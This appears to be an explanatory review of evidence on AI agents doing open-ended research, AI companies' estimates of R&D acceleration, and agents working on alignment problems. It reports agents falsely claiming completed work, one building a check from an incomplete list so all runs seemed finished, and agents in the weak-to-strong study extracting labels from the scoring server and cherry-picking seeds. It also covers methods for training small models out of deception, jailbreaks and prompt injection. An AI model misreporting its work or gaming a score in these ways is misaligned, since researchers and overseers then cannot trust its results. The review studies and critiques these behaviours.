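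A more serious objection is that the original researchers spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. No person attempted either question in six days, so the results do not show that agents did worse than people would have with the same resources. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents answered only one question from each paper and left much of their budget unused. More time therefore probably would not have helped these agents, but there is still no human baseline to compare them with.

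The choice of researchers could also have affected the result. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is not imminent, and they designed the test and interpreted the logs. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early belief. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say they want future core teams to include people who disagree with them. They also plan to repeat the evaluations regularly. The paper announces follow-up runs with more questions and with Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

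### Fifteen follow-up papers with newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on research directions that nobody had yet pursued. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers and listed what each would have to achieve. Most of the follow-ups are not AI research, since the subjects include quantum computing and plasma physics as well as scientific machine learning, but all the experiments run on computers. About half of the directions are exploratory, such as finding where a method fails.

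The agents had no time limit and could read all the requirements in advance. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times. None of them met every requirement, although the newest models came closest:

| Model | Research requirements met | Integrity checks passed | Papers that passed every integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 98% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 90% | 4 of 15 |
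| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 89% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 57% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 65% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 54% | 0 of 15 |

No agent succeeded on any paper, partly because success meant meeting every requirement. If a paper had 20 requirements and an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. But the agents also did poorly by a looser standard, with Astra meeting at least 90% of the scientists' success conditions on only 4 of its 15 papers. Astra's lead is less certain because it graded all the agents' work, including its own. Any bias in its own favour would have made a perfect paper more likely, but Astra still produced none.

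Lee and colleagues found much more false reporting than Kirgis and colleagues did. In 68 of the 135 papers, agents claimed to have completed work they had not done. Nine of those papers came from Opus 4.8, which had been fairly honest in the shadow evaluations, perhaps partly because it was instructed to double-check subagents there. Lee and colleagues also compared each paper with its code and logs item by item, which would expose errors that a more general reading might miss.

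The agents' logs contain some of the same problems as the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 submissions by hand and found checks that were too lenient in 58 of them. In 34, the agent recorded that it had not met a requirement instead of fixing the problem. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from the same incomplete list, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished.

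### Nearly a thousand studies by agents

A much larger experiment let agents choose their own hypotheses. Over 12 weeks between August and November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). According to Times Higher Education, people chose broad themes, such as post-training or the inner workings of language models, and agents did the research and discussed it in 229 chat rooms. The organisers' report, also a preprint, compares the agents' papers with recent human preprints.

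AI systems did the rating, not people. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that two AI judges scored 202 agent papers and comparable human papers without knowing which were which:

| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
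| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The rigour scores are doubtful because the judges worked from the text of the papers, and a paper can describe a careful experiment that its code did not carry out. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when serious criticisms led to a check of the code and data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases are not a random sample, so the result does not mean that half of all 936 studies were wrong. But it does show that a high rigour score is weak evidence that a conclusion will survive a check.

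AI judges and human experts may also apply different standards to papers. The alphaXiv judges rated the agents' papers higher than human ones for clarity, but the experts in the shadow evaluations gave clarity scores of 1 and 2 out of 4.

The judges' novelty scores for the human and agent papers differed only slightly, but a simple count shows a much larger gap. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. It does not say who or what made that count. The agents tended to study small, freely available models and make minor changes to existing benchmarks. A lack of ideas may not be the only reason, because the laboratories set the budgets and cheap experiments suit a limited budget. It is also hard to know how independent the agents were, because the laboratories themselves reported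 how much people had helped.

Human judges have found a similar weakness in agents' research proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who did not know the source of each text scored the proposals below papers from 2026 on most dimensions.

### AI-written papers in peer review

AI-written papers had passed peer review before these studies. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who described the system in *Nature*, note that workshops are substantially easier to get into than the main conference. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers for another 2025 conference accepted three of four papers by a system called Carl, although people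 had helped with them to varying degrees.

In the same year, a paper by another system, Zochi, reached the main proceedings of a leading language-research conference, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written work, took place that October. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, AI reviewers cut 315 submissions to 80, and people then helped choose the 48 presented.

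Acceptance is weak evidence because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. Reviewers also rarely rerun the experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which ten of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, and people then found invented or unsupported claims in accepted work.

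### Why agents stall

Agents stall most often when they have no metric for their progress. In the shadow evaluations, they could fix a crashed machine because they could see whether the fix had worked. They had no comparable way to tell whether an experiment was large enough, or whether six failed approaches meant a seventh would fail too.

*rTaste* (2026) tested such choices more directly. Agents read recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and three language models later judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The agents were much worse at choosing among their own ideas, and there was no evidence that an agent's favourite experiment was better than the first one it wrote down. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), where agents design experiments for simulated versions of real laboratories, Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without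 running a test that could rule out the alternatives.

Agents can stall even when they can check their score at any time, as they did in ResearchGym. An agent can learn from its score that an idea has failed, but not what to try next.

One possible explanation is a poor scaffold. Eight of the 12 co-authors in the survey thought beforehand that a better scaffold might fix a failed run, and three more were sure it would. A reader commenting on the AI as Normal Technology essay suggested that the scaffold may affect how an agent budgets, restarts and decides when its work is good enough. The results so far give this explanation limited support. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes with its maker's own scaffold, as did most of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw using the logs from their pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes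 based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

The strongest opposing claim comes from *ScientistTwo* (2026), which describes a specialised research system. Its developers say that the system succeeded on 86 of 107 research problems and can write papers that meet the standard of top AI conferences, but they appear to have relied on an AI reviewer for the scores. Experts in the subjects need to check this claim, because in the shadow evaluations the most lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of papers that human experts later rejected outright.

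Another explanation is that models lose track of a long project, but this does not explain the worst decisions in the shadow evaluations well. It does fit the ignored page limits and the PostTrainBench agent that broke a rule it had acknowledged hours earlier. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an earlier set of case studies in which three of four research ideas failed, also lists loss of memory and context among its six main problems. In the shadow evaluations, however, both projects failed in much the same way, although the OpenClaw bug wiped the TabPFN agent's working context 14 times and the personas agent's only five. The personas agent also abandoned two of its three methods within five hours, when its plan was still recent.

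The third explanation is that developers train models mainly on tasks that a program can score. In reinforcement learning, a program can reward faster code much more easily than a wise decision to abandon a project. This explanation fits the overall pattern best, and the small model that Du and colleagues trained shows how much practice on scored tasks can raise performance on similar ones. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody has compared otherwise identical models trained with and without practice at open-ended research. *Scientist World* (2026) turns 1,000 published papers into scored environments for training research agents. Training on these might improve how agents carry out experiments, but each environment still provides a score, which open-ended research lacks.

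Training on open-ended research would need a reliable judge of research quality. Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviewers might eventually fill that role, since the agents' own reviewers rejected every draft and found many of the faults the experts found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have made the same decisions.

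## Results in day-to-day research and development work

In everyday research, a person working with an agent can choose the question, notice a weak experiment and take over when the agent stalls, so agents may be more useful than they were in the shadow evaluations. Benchmark scores may still overstate their usefulness, because someone has to explain each task and check the result. The most direct test is to have people do some of their tasks with AI and some without, and compare how long the tasks take.

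### Two trials with open-source developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran its first randomized trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

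The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The mistaken belief still matters, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In this trial, 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial.

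| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

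A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would cut three of them to two hours and the other seven to nine hours. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer withheld those three tasks, the trial would measure a saving of only 10%.

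The tasks that developers did submit caused problems too. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long the first task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026 and that its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

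METR is considering other trial designs. It could give everyone fixed tasks so that nobody could withhold any, but the trial would no longer measure people's ordinary work. It could also assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or none, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part. As people come to depend on AI, fairly comparing work done with and without it becomes harder.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

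AI companies can study far more work than METR can, because they have records of what their researchers ask agents to do. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents completed such tasks without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to classify each task as a success or a failure, and grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need, without timing anyone. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed a good deal of research work, since a misleading analysis is harder to notice than a crashed program. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two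 reports may not be comparable.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of easier tasks and 25% of harder ones. If the easier tasks grow from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind. A change in tasks can also make agents' improvement look smaller than it is, since people tend to give an agent harder work as they come to trust it.

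OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work for 1 August to 18 October shows differences that large. Some of the rates below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
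| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap. Monitoring may also score well partly because each check is short. Even so, agents did worst at writing code, which is surprising given the benchmark results. Inference code has to work inside a large system that many other people depend on, which is much harder than improving a single timed script.

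Agents also contribute to tasks they cannot finish alone. In the September data, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If 13% of tasks this long succeeded unaided, the total success rate would be above 26%. People have to spend time helping the agents and checking work that only looks finished, which TechRadar reports can contain mistakes that take substantial correction.

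OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth using. The median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, twice what an engineer at $150 an hour would cost for an eight-hour day. At the 90th percentile, it reached $23,000. Each researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, up from half a workday in May. The dollar figures are not OpenAI's actual costs, and they can rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model. Neither they nor the running times measure how much research gets done.

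OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of 60 with agents is worth the same as a team of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. However, these were hypothetical questions, and the staff did not have to make the trades.

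### Doubled or flat

Naam thought OpenAI's earlier data, from January to July, showed almost no progress. The July results were about the same as the average for the whole period. Agents completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Naam estimated their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, at roughly 15 minutes. After the November report, Naam still found that this horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

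OpenAI's doubled success rate and Naam's nearly flat horizon can both be right. METR's time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how. The calculation below places each of OpenAI's two groups of tasks at its geometric middle, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents succeeded far more often on long tasks, but the curve became flatter, as it would if they still failed on many short ones. The 80% values are very uncertain because each curve has only two points. For example, if the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

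Some failures on short tasks may have little to do with the model. Naam notes that researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and that the agents' tools can fail. Like faulty benchmark tasks, such tasks limit even a perfect agent's success rate, so a very good agent's success rate may stay close to 80% for a long time. Naam's estimate tries to adjust for this. However, how often an agent fails matters more than why it fails to a researcher deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

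The 50% horizon of about two hours is also much shorter than METR's benchmark figures. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about seven times as long. Researchers' familiarity with their own code could explain this gap. But it would not explain the whole gap if OpenAI's newer models would have much longer benchmark horizons, or if OpenAI's estimates already assume a person who is new to the code.

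### Who had the ideas

Success rates don't measure who decided what was worth doing, so OpenAI asked researchers to name the core ideas behind two of its models and say where they came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and that the models helped put the ideas into practice.

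Pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

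These are recollections from a small group of people, who may give themselves too much credit. Credit is also hard to assign when an idea works only after a modification. But the answers agree with the usage data in the September report, where high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. They also fit the shadow evaluations, in which agents ran experiments well but chose and interpreted them badly. Some of OpenAI's researchers said agents still lack "research taste", though one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

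### Why ten times faster coding is not ten times faster research

Naam compared three of OpenAI's measures with their 2025 averages. Researchers used 124 times as many tokens and engineers shipped about 7 times as many lines of code, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Computing power had also grown, so even the increase in experiments may not be entirely due to agents.

A gain in one stage of a project shrinks when it is averaged over the whole. If coding takes up a share *f* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

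1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*)

If a project takes 100 days and 40 of them are coding, making coding ten times faster would cut the coding to 4 days and the project to 64, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even instant coding would leave 60 days of other work, for a speed-up of 1.67 times.

The formula assumes that people do the same project as before, but they also do things that used to be too much trouble, such as building a tool to look through their data. Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's time-horizon paper, estimated the effect at Anthropic, whose contributors now merge 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half the work and the other half could not speed up or shrink, the pace of research could at most double, and so could the amount of code it needed. An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers are writing more code per piece of research.

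Kwa assumed that extra code is useful, but that each additional line adds less. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's original share of the work. With 8 times as much code, and coding originally half of the work, the result is 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8 times the output. The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2 times.

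Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa gives the example of colleagues at METR redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. His best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but he says others at METR disagree.

More productive researchers still have to wait for computers. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the gain in labour raised to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the gain in computing power raised to the power of 0.45. With no extra computing power, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make progress only 1.8 times as fast. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

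### Anthropic's estimates of its own pace

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. According to Naam, Anthropic's chart shows that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the research and development but did none of it fully autonomously.

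All the company figures are self-reported, except where METR examined Anthropic's data, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Measures | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 46% | Share of delegated 2-to-4-hour tasks that agents completed alone | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 26% | Share of research and development that Claude led under supervision | Anthropic's own models |
| Anthropic, 4 times | Productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
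| Anthropic, 1.9 times | Faster growth in its models' benchmark scores | METR, from Anthropic's data |

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% therefore do not show that OpenAI has automated more. If researchers delegated only a tenth of their work, agents could succeed on nearly half of that tenth and still do less than 5% of the total.

The staff estimates come from a survey described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. In informal polls in October, staff put the gain from the newest internal model at about 12 times, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry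 over to the whole company. The developers in METR's first trial had been wrong about whether AI was helping them.

Anthropic itself estimated in April that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the survey's 4. That is a much more pessimistic conversion than Greenblatt's. If the overall speed-up is again a power of the productivity gain, the two compare as follows:

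| Staff productivity | Overall speed-up, from Anthropic's estimate | Overall speed-up, from Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 3.9 times |

Greenblatt's formula implies that a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would already have doubled Anthropic's pace of progress in April. Anthropic wrote then that it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. Either staff had overestimated their gains or faster staff speed up progress less than the formula assumes, and the survey results are not enough to tell which.

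Anthropic's estimates rose over the following months. In August, it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure of this in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

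METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff before publishing its own estimate in November. It used an index that combines many benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

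Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Applying that share to the 1.9 gives a speed-up from AI of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times, which is less than a doubling. The upper end of the confidence interval would give 2.4, so METR's figures do not rule out a doubling.

Others doubt that AI caused so much of the acceleration. Naam argues that Anthropic's public models improved quickly partly because the company was catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and smaller experiments.

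Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

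The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at research as a whole. Staff told METR that most progress still came from people working with AI, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

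## Agents working on safety research problems

Most of the tests so far involve making models faster or more capable. One exception is the shadow evaluation on personas, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent an open question about controlling models' behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers and fellows also published two studies of agents working on safety problems that a program can score. In both, the agents beat the human baseline by a wide margin.

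### A weak teacher and a stronger student

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Human trainers would sometimes label a good answer as bad, and a system that copied their labels would learn their mistakes. Researchers can't yet study this problem with a superhuman system, so they use two language models. A small, weak model labels the training examples in place of a human. A stronger model then learns from those labels, and researchers measure how much it outperforms the weak one.

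In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and the student were small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights respectively. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could train the student however they liked and send its predictions to a server, which returned a score.

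That score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*s*<sub>student</sub> − *s*<sub>weak</sub>) / (*s*<sub>ceiling</sub> − *s*<sub>weak</sub>)

Here *s*<sub>weak</sub> is the teacher's accuracy, *s*<sub>student</sub> is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *s*<sub>ceiling</sub> is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of (64.6 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student with a PGR of 1 would match the 80% ceiling, so it would still get a fifth of the questions wrong.

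### Nine agents against two researchers

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their time would have cost $16,800, slightly less than the agents.

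The agents had two advantages in this comparison, though. They could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test questions. Luck probably raised that figure somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the examples whose labels fitted the patterns the strong model already recognised in the text. Wen and colleagues had expected many of these directions to fail. They say understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

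Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (ways of inspecting a model's inner workings) or giving some training examples more weight. Nine other agents that started without suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made slower progress. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these nine still reached almost three times the human baseline.

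In trial runs, agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow or gave them specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. Without a fixed workflow, they tended to test an idea with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful role in this research was proposing directions. That seems too strong, because people also chose the problem, built the datasets and decided what would count as success, which turned out to be difficult.

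### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had also prepared a maths task and a coding task, in which the student judges whether a solution is correct. In maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. These tricks produce correct labels, but the experiment is meant to test how much a student can learn from an unreliable teacher. The researchers therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat task, which was harder to game.

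Agents also found a way to extract correct labels from the scoring server. An agent can submit its predictions, change one and submit again. If the score rises, the new prediction is correct. If the test in the earlier example had 1,000 questions, correcting one answer would raise the PGR by 0.005. The agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model with many different random starting conditions, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one.

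None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers fixed the environment. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

### Other tasks and a larger model

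The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to the maths and coding tasks to test whether they worked elsewhere. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, the latter about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at coding. That method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

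The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training system, but it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. The method works only if the untrained model clearly prefers some replies to others, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

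The failed trial means that the 0.97 result is evidence only about two small models and one dataset. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that agents are particularly good at finding tricks that suit a specific model and dataset. The agents' methods might still work on large models, since this was one trial and the researchers tried only one simple way of measuring the model's preferences.

### Training small models to behave better

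*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and falling for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours.

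First, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. The five agents then worked in rounds. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. After another model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agent began the next round in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had tried. This avoided the long, repeatedly compressed histories that may have caused problems in the shadow evaluations.

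Chen and colleagues banned training data that came from the agents or from any larger model. Otherwise, the easiest way to improve a small model would have been to train it to imitate Claude. That would have revealed little about the agents' research ability, and it would not help a developer whose strongest model is the one that misbehaves. The researchers also banned data from the benchmarks. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs instead.

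For deception, the best method used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. If it had seen only false statements, it might have learned to contradict everything.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the score on every benchmark to get above zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would score zero, while closing 40% on all three would score 40%.

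The values below come from the first version of the paper, which had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Time to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Almost immediate |
| Deception | 82% | 9.7 hours |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 2.8 hours |
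| Jailbreaks | 67% | 14.5 hours |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 hours |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 hours |
| Hallucination (claims that the source does not support) | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 hours |

### What the scores leave out

A model can appear safer by becoming less useful, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the target model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This check was fairly loose: with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass.

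Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some of the runs used the same target model, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. The revised paper says the methods "largely" preserve capability, a qualification that the first version lacked.

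For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and their top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The improvements also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The most demanding test was an automated audit called Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new situations, tried to provoke the failure in a conversation, and rated the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods improved the ratings for nearly every failure, but not always by as much as the benchmark scores suggested:

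| Failure | Untrained model | Method from the middle of the ranking | Reported method | Share of the way to a rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 28% |

For prompt injection, the 86% is close to the 79% from the benchmarks. For deception, the method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but achieved only 28% of the possible improvement in the audit. In both cases, a middling method did about as well in the audit as the one the agents reached after many more rounds. Much of their later progress on the benchmarks therefore made little difference to how the model behaved in new situations. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they cannot tell whether the benchmarks, the small models or the short training runs limited the improvement.

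### Optimising against a single benchmark

The results were much worse when agents had only one benchmark to improve. In one experiment on prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. For the other two benchmarks in the original set, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%.

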